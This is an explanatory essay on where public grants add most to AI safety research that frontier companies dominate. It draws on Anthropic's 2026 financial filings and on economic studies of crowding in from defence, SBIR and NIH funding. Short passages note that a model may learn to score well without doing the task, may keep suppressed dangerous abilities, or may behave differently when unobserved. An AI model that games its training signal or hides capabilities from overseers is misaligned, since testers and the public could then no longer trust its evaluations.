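# Where public research funding adds most to AI safety work led by companies

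## Public funding in a field led by companies

AI safety research is technical work intended to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through faults or misuse. The field developed partly in universities and charities. Frontier companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, now do a large share of the work and set much of its direction. Governments also fund safety research through grants, research agencies and public testing institutes. Their budgets for this work are very small compared with the companies' own, so a public funder needs to know which research would not happen without its money.

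### Alignment and assurance

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a scoring model to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the original model towards answers that score well. Much alignment research deals with ways this method can fail, for instance when a model learns to score well without doing the task, or when its work becomes too difficult for any human to check.

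Assurance means producing evidence that lets someone other than the developer, such as a hospital or a regulator, judge whether a system is safe enough for a given use. Testers might spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a cyberattack. Engineers might use formal verification, in which a machine checks a mathematical proof that software meets its written specification. A developer can succeed at alignment and still fail at assurance, because a model may behave well in every situation it meets while nobody outside the company has good grounds for believing that it will.

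Some research, such as interpretability, serves both purposes. Interpretability explains a model's behaviour, often by studying its internal workings, and can help a developer correct a fault or an outsider find one. But assurance requires a higher standard. According to *We have no science of safe AI*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), RLHF, capability tests and interpretability all have basic limits that prevent them from giving strong assurance, and current methods often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it. Suppression may be good enough for a company that wants to ship a product, but it should worry an outside examiner, because a test may miss an ability that is suppressed but still present.

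### Why so much of the work happens inside companies

Much of this research requires access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Interpretability researchers have to examine the activity inside the model, and alignment researchers often have to retrain it and compare the results. Companies usually keep the weights of their best models private, partly for commercial reasons and partly because nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Outsiders can query these models through a paid interface, which returns answers but doesn't show the model's internal activity, or study models whose developers have released the weights. Findings from released models may not hold for the newest private ones.

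Computing power is the next obstacle, because testing a training method means training models, often many times. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion in the same period of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of that goes to building and running products, but a safety team inside the company can ask for a share of it, which a university group cannot do.

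Companies also see how people use their products. Real conversations reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but companies are slow to share these conversations because of privacy concerns and commercial caution.

Companies also offer salaries and shares that universities and civil services rarely match, because someone who can train large models is as useful to a product team as to a safety team. The pool of safety researchers is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety research has about 600 full-time equivalents, up from about 300 in 2022. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Both counts are rough and depend on who is included, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is doing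 both safety and product work.

### Company money and public money in 2026

On 2 November 2026 Anthropic added its third-quarter results to its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission ahead of a planned share sale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion from July to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put the company's signed purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure and spread over roughly two decades.

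The US government's non-defence spending on AI research and development, including safety research, was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. In 2021, a national commission had recommended that this spending reach $16 billion by fiscal year 2025. One company's operating expenses for a single quarter of 2026 were more than five times the $3.3 billion the government spent in that full year.

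Governments set aside far less money for safety in particular. Britain, one of the larger public funders, announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, and the Alignment Project, a grant fund that the Institute runs with partners, opened in 2025 with £15 million. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the Institute's American counterpart. These are opening commitments, several of them meant to last for years, and some of the Alignment Project's money comes from partners outside government. Together they total around $240 million at $1.33 to the pound, which would cover about a day and a quarter of Anthropic's operating expenses at the third-quarter 2026 rate of about $190 million a day.

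That comparison sets public safety money against everything a company spends, but comparing it with the company's safety spending would be more useful. Neither Nolan nor EconoTimes gives a figure for safety research in their reports on the filing. Rijo describes new wording about safety in the amended version, where Anthropic warns investors that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules tying safeguards to what its models can do. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Such a warning doesn't show how much the company spends to reduce the risk.

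Even a published figure would need careful interpretation, because so much alignment work is also product work. But the orders of magnitude are fairly clear. Olson wrote that company investment in safety roles looks like "a rounding error" beside spending on making systems more powerful. If so, the amount is still large by the standards of public funding, since one per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses for that quarter would be $175 million.

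The company also has plenty of cash. Nolan puts its liquidity at $146.6 billion at the end of September, counting cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. When a company with this much money leaves a piece of safety research undone, it is probably because the work would not be profitable, the right people are busy with something else, or managers rank it low, rather than because the company lacks funds. A grant that only gives the company more cash removes none of these obstacles.

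### Why a company may spend too little

Economists call something a public good, as with clean air, when one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut others out. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They argue that everyone gains from safer systems, while the company that takes safety measures pays for them out of its own profits. Each company and country then has a reason to wait for others to pay, and total spending on safety falls short of what would be best for all of them together.

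Research has a further problem, which economists call spillover, where benefits go to people or firms other than the one that paid. A company that publishes a better way to detect deception in models gives that method to its competitors. It could keep the method secret, but then the method would protect only that company's own customers. In Blomquist and colleagues' terms, secrecy turns a public good into a club good, which any number of people can share but from which the owner can exclude others. This is one reason for a public funder to insist on publication, even when a company might have done the research itself.

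Much of the possible harm also falls on people who have no dealings with the company. If a model helps someone attack a power grid, most of the victims will not be the company's customers. The company could lose business and have to pay damages, but a bad enough accident could cost far more than everything the company owns.

Competition also puts pressure on companies not to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the original October filing, concluded that Anthropic would slow development only alongside the rest of the industry. Mowshowitz also took the core business plan to be using AI to speed up AI research, with the company telling investors that it would otherwise lose to rivals. On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks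 to improve security and alignment. A company in a race can therefore accept some delay for safety on its own, but one case is too little to show whether it could accept a much longer one.

### Why it still spends something

The most obvious reason companies fund safety research themselves is that customers want models that behave reliably. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic $100,000 or more over the previous twelve months, and about 250 brought more than $10 million. A bank that uses a model on its accounts wants it to follow instructions and keep its data confidential, so research that makes the model do this at least partly pays for itself. A public scandal would also reduce sales, and a company that expects regulation has an interest in having its safeguards ready and perhaps in shaping the rules.

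Blomquist and colleagues discuss a case in which a public good may be provided despite free-riding, because one actor has enough resources and enough at stake to provide it alone, whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but a company with $17 billion of revenue in a quarter may also be willing to fund, on its own, the safety research that protects that revenue.

Some people at these companies also joined because they worry about the technology, and Anthropic has written part of that concern into its legal form. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake can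 generally elect a majority of the board. It is uncertain how much this would restrain a determined management. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

These motives support some research much better than others. Customers quickly notice when a model ignores what they ask. Very few would notice if nobody had shown how the model behaves when it believes no one is watching, and fewer still would pay extra to have a competitor's model checked. The gap between what companies fund and what is worth funding therefore varies by topic, and a public funder that treats AI safety as a single cause will spend some of its money on work that companies would have done anyway.

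### Additionality, crowding out and crowding in

Additionality is research that nobody would have done without public money. It can be less than the research a grant pays for, because public spending may replace work that companies would have funded or staffed themselves (crowding out). It can also be more, because public spending may lead companies to spend more of their own money on research (crowding in).

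An invented example shows the arithmetic. A government gives a £10 million grant for safety research. Of the work it pays for, £4 million worth is work that a company would have done anyway, which leaves £6 million. To staff the project, the grant holders hire people away from other safety research worth £2 million, and that research stops. The total falls to £4 million. The results then persuade a company to spend £3 million of its own on a follow-up that it had not planned:

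£10m − £4m − £2m + £3m = £7m

The grant has added £7 million of research, or 70p for each pound of public money. An auditor could confirm that the government paid out £10 million and that the company later spent £3 million, but could not look up what the company would have done without the grant. The amount added depends heavily on this. If the company had been about to do £9 million of the work instead of £4 million, the same grant would have added only £2 million.

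The sum also holds only if the company does not spend the £4 million it saved on other safety research. If it did, the total would rise to £11 million. If it spent the money on making its models more powerful, the government would have unintentionally helped to pay for that.

The £2 million lost to poaching deserves more attention than it usually gets because so few people do this work. Suppose a researcher costs £200,000 a year. A £10 million grant would then pay for fifty researcher-years, equivalent to about a twelfth of the technical field working for a year, by the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. A funder avoids most of this loss by recruiting mathematicians or security engineers from outside the field. Paying established safety researchers to change employers may add very little, however good the project is.

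CSIS is confident that public and private research are complements, and that public money attracts private money instead of driving it out. Its evidence is mostly historical. Federal agencies paid for early AI programs, neural networks and language processing, and companies later built products on them. But governments made many of those investments before there was much of an industry to crowd out. In 2026, companies already have well-funded safety teams, so this history is weak evidence for the effect of public funding on safety research. Economists who have measured the effect in other fields have found that public funding sometimes increases private research spending and sometimes reduces it. CSIS also lists interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy as research that offers a single company little short-term return, yet Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams.

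### Research added and risk reduced

Additionality measures the amount of extra research, not its results. The £7 million of extra research in the example might produce a method that fails, or one that works but that no company adopts. It might also make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that some safety measures advance capabilities as a by-product and some require advanced capabilities to carry out. For example, alignment researchers helped to develop RLHF, which also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to the public. CFG also complains that companies sometimes present capability gains as safety progress, which makes it difficult for a funder to tell what it has paid for.

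The error can also go the other way. A £1 million grant for a test that keeps one dangerous model off the market might reduce risk more than the whole £7 million. This could be true even if half of the £1 million paid for work that a company would eventually have done, because the grant made the test available in time.

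## Defence research budgets and what companies spend themselves

Economists can estimate what companies would have spent without public money by comparing industries whose public funding rose with industries whose funding did not. Military budgets suit this comparison because governments change them in response to wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with how well any one industry's research is going. The budgets are also large. The US government spent about $78 billion on defence research and development (R&D) in 2016, 57 per cent of all its R&D spending.

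In the working paper *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used defence research budgets to test whether public research money leads companies to spend more or less of their own. Their journal article (2025) reports that a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research leads companies in the same industry to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money. This is among the most careful evidence in any field for this effect, known as crowding in.

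### The industries and firms

The study uses two sets of data. The first covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1987 to 2009. It divides the research companies carry out into a part they pay for and a part the government pays for. Only the first part counts as private spending, so a grant doesn't automatically raise the private figure.

The second dataset covers 1980 to 2015 and comes from a French government survey of firms that do research. After dropping firms that appeared only once, Moretti and colleagues had about 12,500 firms, each observed for six or seven years on average. This let them compare a firm with itself before and after it received a subsidy.

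In both sets, public money means money the government pays companies for research, which excludes funding for universities and government laboratories. This matters for AI safety because much of the field's public money goes to universities, charities and public institutes. Moretti and colleagues included research subsidies for non-business institutions as a separate variable and found no significant effect on what companies spent.

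### Predicted defence spending as an instrument

A simple comparison of public and private spending could overstate or understate the effect of subsidies. If ministers favour industries that are already growing, company spending will rise after the subsidy, but it would have risen anyway. If ministers favour industries in trouble, a subsidy that works may look useless because company spending was already falling.

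Part of this problem yields to ordinary statistical controls. The study allows for lasting differences between industries in each country, for shocks that hit an industry everywhere in the same year, and for each country's own trend. With those controls in place, the basic equation is

log(private research) = α × log(public research in the previous year) + controls

where α is the elasticity, the percentage change in private research that follows a one per cent change in public research. The controls do not catch a French government that gives more to aerospace just when French aerospace, in particular, is doing well.

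For that, economists use an instrument, a variable that changes public funding but has no other route to company spending. Moretti and colleagues built theirs by multiplying two numbers:

predicted defence research = industry's share × country's total defence research budget

The share comes from how the United States and France divided their defence research among industries the year before, weighted by how closely the country's patents resemble American and French ones. Suppose a country's defence research budget rises from €1 billion to €1.2 billion, and the shares are 40 per cent for aerospace and 0.1 per cent for textiles. The predicted rise is €80 million for aerospace and €200,000 for textiles, regardless of how the country actually divided the money. The analysis then uses only the changes in public funding that this prediction can explain.

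Defence research budgets changed a good deal for political reasons. American defence research fell after the Cold War, then rose from 0.45 per cent of national income in 2001 to 0.60 per cent in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September. Germany kept cutting its military over the same period.

Such an attack also leads companies to expect more orders for aircraft and weapons, and they may spend their own money on research in anticipation, which weakens this evidence. Moretti and colleagues therefore tested whether military spending on purchases and pay, excluding research, also predicted research spending. It should have if expected orders were driving the result, but it did not. They still concede that expected demand may play some part.

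### The estimate and its limits

The preferred elasticity for the OECD industries is 0.518, with a standard error of 0.204 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.92. That rules out crowding out in these industries, but the response could be anywhere from faint to nearly proportional. The simple correlation, without the instrument, is below 0.17. Two possible explanations for the gap are that governments tended to help struggling industries and that errors in the data weakened the simple correlation.

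The French firms responded less. The preferred estimate of their elasticity is 0.119, with a standard error of 0.069, so the 95 per cent range just includes zero. Moretti and colleagues suggest that the industry figure may be higher because research at one firm prompts its neighbours to do more, which a comparison of single firms would miss.

The estimate also changed between drafts. ITIF (2019), a summary of the first version by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave the private response to a 10 per cent rise as 4.3 per cent. The later increase to more than 5 per cent is well inside the margin of error, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figure.

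Moretti and colleagues warn against reading the result as a case for larger defence budgets. They did not compare defence research with other ways of encouraging innovation, or weigh its benefits against the cost of the taxes that pay for it. Their main estimate also covers effects only one year ahead.

### Converting an elasticity into dollars

A funder wants to know how many private dollars follow a public dollar, and an elasticity does not answer that directly, because it compares percentages. The conversion takes one step:

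extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

The study's example is the American aerospace industry in 2002. The government paid for $4,306 million of the industry's research, of which about $3,026 million was for defence, and companies paid for $5,349 million. Removing the defence money would have cut public funding by 70 per cent. Multiplying 70 per cent by 0.518 gives a fall of about 36 per cent in private spending, or $1,948 million. Each defence dollar therefore brought in about 64 cents of private spending, which is 0.518 times the ratio of private to public spending (1.24).

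Even this estimate is a stretch, because an elasticity describes small changes and a 70 per cent cut is very large. Compounding the elasticity over the whole cut, instead of multiplying once, gives about $2.5 billion. A London School of Economics blog post had put the figure at $1,632 million, using the lower elasticity from the earlier draft.

The table applies the formula to the study's other averages and to a hypothetical field in which companies spend a hundred times as much as the government. The two average ratios follow from the published dollar and euro figures.

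| Setting | Elasticity | Private ÷ public spending | Extra private money per unit of public money |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aerospace, 2002 | 0.518 | 1.24 | $0.64 |
| French firms, average | 0.119 | about 7 | €0.85 |
| OECD industries, average | 0.518 | about 12 | $6 |
| Invented field | 0.518 | 100 | $52 |

ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) reported that every dollar of US defence research leads to an additional 52 cents of private research. That figure appears to be the elasticity of 0.518, mistakenly read as a dollar amount without the conversion. Two years earlier, ITIF had done the conversion and found that $70 billion of defence research in 2004 led to about $71 billion of private research, or roughly one dollar for each dollar.

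The conversion itself does not work for AI. Anthropic's operating expenses of about $70 billion a year are a rough stand-in for the industry's research spending, since they include much that is not research but leave out research by other companies. That is about 21 times the federal budget for non-defence AI research, so the formula implies that each extra federal dollar would lead to $11 of private research.

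Applied to safety research, an elasticity of 0.518 gives absurd results. If companies spend $1 billion a year on it and the government pays them $1 million towards it, doubling the government's contribution would raise company spending by 43 per cent, or more than $400 million. The implied effect of each extra public dollar grows as the public budget shrinks, and becomes infinite at zero.

The problem is that the equation assumes, for convenience, that company spending responds by the same percentage whether the government pays for half of an industry's research or a thousandth of it. This is reasonable for estimating an average across 26 industries. But no company will rearrange a billion-dollar research budget because a rival won a small grant, and nothing in the defence data suggests otherwise.

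The three reasons Moretti and colleagues give for crowding in also apply unevenly to frontier AI companies. Public money can pay for laboratories and training that a company then uses for its own projects, but this reason is weaker for a company that already has its laboratories. Public money can also help firms that have trouble borrowing, which hardly applies to a company with as much cash as Anthropic. Finally, it can produce knowledge that makes other firms' research more worthwhile. Only this last effect seems likely to work well in AI safety, and it depends on the recipient publishing what it finds.

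### Defence and non-defence research

Military research is often secret, which limits what others can learn from it. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, therefore separated it from civilian research. They classified every major change since the Second World War in the research money that Congress granted to five agencies or their predecessors, to isolate the changes that the state of the economy had not caused. They then tracked the American economy for up to fifteen years after each of these.

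An increase in civilian research funding large enough to add one per cent to the government's stock of research capital eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2 per cent, though the effect became clear only after eight years or more. For defence research, there was little sign of a lasting gain within fifteen years. Civilian increases paid for more basic research, much of it at universities and government laboratories, while defence increases went mostly to developing and improving products, with businesses doing more of the work.

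Their findings on private spending complicate those of Moretti and colleagues. Company research rose by a fairly small amount after civilian increases and by more after defence increases, but the rise after defence increases later reversed. The OECD study measures effects one year ahead, so it could capture the early rise and miss the reversal. This is only a possible reconciliation, because the two studies use very different methods and samples, but it suggests caution about treating 0.518 as a permanent effect.

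Theory doesn't firmly predict the timing. *Public R&D, private R&D and growth* (Huang, Lai and Peretto, 2025) uses a mathematical model of the US economy and finds that public and private research can move in opposite directions at first and then together in the long run. This early crowding out ends in the model because firms enter and leave the market. New firms can't easily enter frontier AI because training a leading model is expensive, so crowding out might last longer there.

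In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, written for the US Congressional Budget Office, Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026) estimate that an extra federal dollar of civilian research adds 25 cents of research spending from other sources over ten years. Those sources include state and local governments as well as companies.

That figure is a far better starting point for a safety funder than $6 or $11, because it measures dollars directly and covers civilian research, most of which takes place outside companies. But it rests mainly on data that Fieldhouse and Mertens assembled, in which most of the variation comes from changes to NASA's budget, and research on rockets has little in common with research on language models. Campbell and colleagues also mention an older estimate of about 70 cents of private money per federal dollar of basic research, although it does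 not convert neatly into a ten-year figure.

Moretti and colleagues also found that public research in one country raises company research in the same industry abroad, while private research abroad has no effect, or a negative one, on company research at home. They suggest this may be because governments require publication or pay for more basic work. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States captures only about half of the productivity gains from its own civilian research. A British safety grant could likewise lead a company in San Francisco to do more research, which British spending statistics would not include.

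### How far the wider literature agrees

A generation ago, researchers were much less sure that public funding crowds in companies' own research spending. Campbell and colleagues note that a leading review of studies from before 2000 called the evidence "ambivalent". A 2000 study by Scott Wallsten found that US grants to small firms displaced the firms' own research spending about dollar for dollar. Later work has been more favourable. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026) reviewed about twenty years of research and concluded that subsidies and tax credits lead companies to spend more of their own money.

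But journals may prefer studies that find a clear effect, which would make the average published result too favourable. Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, pooled the results of 52 studies of firms and tried to adjust for this bias and for differences in method. They rejected crowding out but found no evidence of "substantial additionality".

Dimos and Pugh use the term more narrowly than this discussion has so far, to mean private money on top of the subsidy. If a £1 million grant neither displaces company money nor attracts any, it still pays for £1 million of research that would not otherwise have happened. Their result is therefore consistent with a pound of research for each pound of subsidy. That is somewhat below the $1.25 that Campbell and colleagues estimate for federal money, and both figures are far below $6.

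### Scarce scientists and rising wages

All these studies measure research by spending, which is a poor measure when researchers are scarce. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay. So when the government spends more, it bids up wages, and part of the budget pays the same people more for the same hours.

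Goolsbee tested this with US survey data on the wages of scientific staff. Government research spending raised wages significantly, above all in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article on the findings, adds that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such increases. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore a less likely explanation. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

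The higher wages also affect companies that receive no public money. A computer manufacturer without a government contract has to pay its electrical engineers more to keep them, so it can afford less research on the same budget.

If a company raises salaries to stop government contractors from hiring away its staff, its research spending rises and looks like crowding in, even if the company does no more research. Moretti and colleagues checked for this by looking at the number of research workers and their pay. In simple correlations, the effects on employment were much larger than those on wages, which was reassuring. But when they applied the instrument, the OECD and French firm-level estimates were too imprecise to settle the matter. Fornaro describes another study of OECD countries in which subsidies raised research spending substantially but research employment by less, a pattern that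 could reflect higher pay.

Moretti and colleagues, however, found that the extra private research was associated with higher productivity, which pay rises alone would not produce. Wages probably absorb some of the money in most fields, and how much depends on how quickly new people can enter.

### Safety researchers and computing power

AI safety has few researchers and rich employers, the conditions that worried Goolsbee. At £200,000 each, as in the earlier example, the 600 or so people in technical safety research cost £120 million a year. A new £10 million grant raises the total to £130 million. If nobody new can join the field that year and other employers keep their budgets fixed, average pay rises to about £217,000. The grant holders hire 46 people, all from other safety jobs, and the amount of research does not change.

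If the workforce instead grows by one per cent for each one per cent rise in pay, pay goes up by about 4 per cent and the field gains about 24 people. The grant holders employ 48, so half of the people they appear to have added are new to the field. In practice, frontier companies can easily match an outside offer, so they would raise their budgets and keep more of their staff. The grant would then buy less while appearing to crowd in private money.

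The supply of researchers can grow over time. The field has doubled since 2022, which shows that people enter when there are jobs for them, though it is unknown how many came because of higher pay. Engineers from related work can move over within months, but training new specialists is slow. In the data that Campbell and colleagues take from Fieldhouse and Mertens, the number of new science and engineering doctorates hardly changes until about six years after an increase in civilian research funding, and peaks after about ten years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a doctoral programme that began on the same day would not have had its full effect by the end of 2026.

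Computing power is also expensive, but public safety budgets are too small to raise its price. Governments' entire opening commitments of $240 million would have covered less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A grant for computing therefore takes little away from other safety researchers, although high prices limit how many experiments it can fund.

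## Public grants to firms and universities

Grant competitions provide the best evidence on which applicants a funder should choose and how large a grant to give them. An applicant who narrowly won usually resembles one who narrowly lost, so if the winners later do better, the grant is probably the reason. Funders can't make these decisions from averages across whole industries.

### Early and later grants to energy firms

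Under the US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), eleven federal agencies must spend 3.2 per cent of their budgets for outside research on firms with fewer than 500 employees. A firm first applies for an award, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to show within about nine months that its idea works. Winners can then apply for up to $1 million over two years for a fuller demonstration. The government doesn't take shares in the firms or require matching money.

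Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied the programme at the Department of Energy. Officials there ranked the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, and a separate office decided how many to fund, usually one or two. The officials did not know the cutoff when ranking, so they could not easily place a favoured firm just high enough to win. Howell compared firms just above and just below the cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. The two groups looked alike beforehand in age, location and earlier patents.

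An early award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, money that specialist investors put into young firms in return for shares. In a draft of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), that chance rose from 10 to 19 per cent, and the chance of earning any revenue rose from 52 to 63 per cent. At those rates, about eleven awards, costing $1.7 million in total, led to one more firm raising venture capital.

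The effect on patents is less certain. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a report to the department, found that winners had 2.5 times as many patents as near losers, after weighting each patent by its later citations. The gain was about 30 per cent in a model that gives less weight to the few firms with very many patents. The summary calls the larger figure a 250 per cent increase, but 2.5 times as many is an increase of 150 per cent.

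The $1 million awards achieved much less per dollar. They doubled a firm's weighted patents but had no detectable effect on its jobs, revenue or wages. Too few firms applied to compare those just above and below the cutoff, so Howell compared all winners with all losers, which should overstate the awards' effect if officials picked the better firms.

One reason for the disappointing result is that many of the best firms did not apply. Howell's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that almost 40 per cent of early winners never applied for the larger award, and that these were disproportionately firms with venture capital. The rules barred applicants from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors. A safety funder that barred changes of strategy would lose the research groups whose first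 results had led them to change direction.

Young firms gained most. Among firms no more than two years old, grant winners took out about twelve times as many patents within three years as they otherwise would have. Firms ten or more years old showed no detectable gain, and each previous award reduced the effect by about a fifth. Howell argues that the grants helped firms that were short of money. Among larger firms that won often, the grants seem to have crowded out private investment. Anthropic is far richer than the young energy start-ups that gained most.

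The awards probably helped firms by paying for prototypes that investors could judge for themselves. Oscilla Power, a Seattle wave-energy firm, won an early award in May 2011 to test its generator and mooring lines. It raised $1.6 million from investors that November, and its chief executive credited the testing. The awards are less likely to have helped as a seal of approval, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so investors had little reason to treat a win as a sign of quality.

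If expert reviewers cannot tell which applicants will succeed, a funder does better to make several small grants than one large one. In AI safety, this works only where a first attempt is cheap. A firm could build a tool for monitoring a model's outputs with $150,000, but it could not train a large model.

Small grants also need short application forms, because AI safety has few researchers and applying takes up their time. Investors and founders told Howell that an application could take one or two employees two months of full-time work. If ten applicants each spent at least two months of one employee's time, they would use at least twenty months of skilled labour. At the £200,000 a year assumed earlier for a safety researcher, twenty months would cost about £330,000, whereas the average competition gave out $255,000, or roughly £190,000.

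### Who chooses the problem

In 2018 the US Air Force began running two kinds of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) competition side by side. Its conventional topics specified a product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. Its open topics let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in each kind of competition, using 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won an SBIR award before.

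Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of getting venture capital by about 12 points, and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards did not improve any of these outcomes, although they were worth $150,000, three times as much as open awards. They seemed to make a firm more likely to win another SBIR award, though the evidence for that is weaker. Officials have long complained about "SBIR mills", firms that depend on SBIR awards and sell little.

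Open topics attracted younger firms, more of them from places like Silicon Valley. The Air Force's decision not to specify products also seems to have helped. Among 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic and later tried an open one, an open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional topics also varied in breadth, which Howell and colleagues measured by how much the proposals differed from one another. Winners patented more when the topic was broad, and the narrowest topics appeared to reduce patenting. Hidden differences between applicants could still, on the most cautious assumptions, account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital.

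Howell and colleagues think open topics worked because firms knew of useful technology that the Air Force did not. AI safety has a similar imbalance, since company researchers often see a new kind of failure long before a civil servant hears of it. But the Air Force also offered winners a route to an enormous customer. Anduril, a military technology start-up, got its first government contract through an open award in 2019 and had won at least $756 million more by the end of 2023. Public funders of AI safety have nothing comparable to offer. *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement* suggests that open calls suit modular technologies with civilian markets and low barriers to entry. A monitoring tool that works with any model fits that description much better than a training method that only a handful of companies could try.

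Open calls also risk funding work that firms would have done anyway. The Air Force encouraged firms to adapt something they were already developing for private customers. A frontier company with the same freedom would probably propose safety work that already serves its products. When work isn't being done because nobody profits from it, the funder has to specify the problem.

A grant competition can specify a topic and still leave the method open. The Department of Energy's 2022 topics included "Advanced Subsurface Energy Technologies", which names a field but no particular device. Howell and colleagues suggest that this breadth is one reason the department's grants did better than conventional Air Force awards. The two programs differ in degree, since Howell's 2014 draft described the department's competitions as "highly specific".

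### Health research and later company patents

University research usually reaches companies through more steps, so its effect is harder to trace. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) traced funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. They linked each grant to the papers that acknowledged it, and those papers to the company patents that cited them.

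Review committees score NIH applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on either side of that cutoff and grouped them by disease and scientific approach. If ten of them concern cell signalling in cancer, about five should get funded. If seven do, the area has received two unexpected grants, worth about $3.2 million at the average of $1.6 million each. These windfalls were unrelated to an area's funding in earlier or later years, so they were probably due to luck rather than promising science.

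An extra $10 million in public grants for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one more patent for every two or three grants. An NBER summary gives a rough estimate, based on share prices and drug revenues, that those patents were worth $13.9 million to $30.2 million to firms and consumers.

Some of those patents might have replaced ones that companies would have taken out without the public research. To check, Azoulay and colleagues also counted company patents on related science that did not cite NIH-funded papers. If public research had crowded out private work, the total number of patents would have risen by less than the number citing NIH-funded papers did. In estimates that relied on detailed controls instead of windfalls, $10 million in NIH funding added about 2.5 citing patents and 3.2 patents in total, so there was no sign of crowding out.

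Moretti and colleagues found no clear response to non-business subsidies, but their findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Azoulay and colleagues. Moretti and colleagues measured spending one year later, while Azoulay and colleagues followed patents for decades.

Half of the additional patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. A funder that judged each grant only by its stated goal would have missed them. Patents held by the academics themselves accounted for only a small part of the effect, so most of the benefit came through published papers that companies read and used. The benefit came slowly, and even after twenty years, fewer than 5 per cent of grants had produced research cited in a patent for an approved treatment.

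### Ideas, people and inventions

Drug companies may be unusually good at using published science. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied US listed companies in all industries from 1980 to 2015. They distinguished between the papers, people with doctorates and patented inventions that universities produce. They then estimated how much of each was relevant to a given company's work, for instance by comparing the text of dissertations with that of the company's patents.

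The study's instrumental variable was the party make-up of the congressional subcommittees that set agency budgets. When politics moved money from one agency to another, universities produced less science relevant to companies whose fields depended on the agency that lost funding.

The table gives the effects of an increase of one standard deviation, a large change by the standards of the data.

| More of this from universities | Company patents | Company papers | Company scientists |
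|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | little effect | little effect | little effect |
| Doctoral dissertations | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| Patented inventions | −51% | −33% | −8% |

Trained people lowered the cost of a company's own research and raised its profits. University inventions reduced companies' own research and their profits, probably because start-ups used the inventions to compete with established companies. The later journal version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, keeps the central finding that university science reaches companies mainly through graduates and patents.

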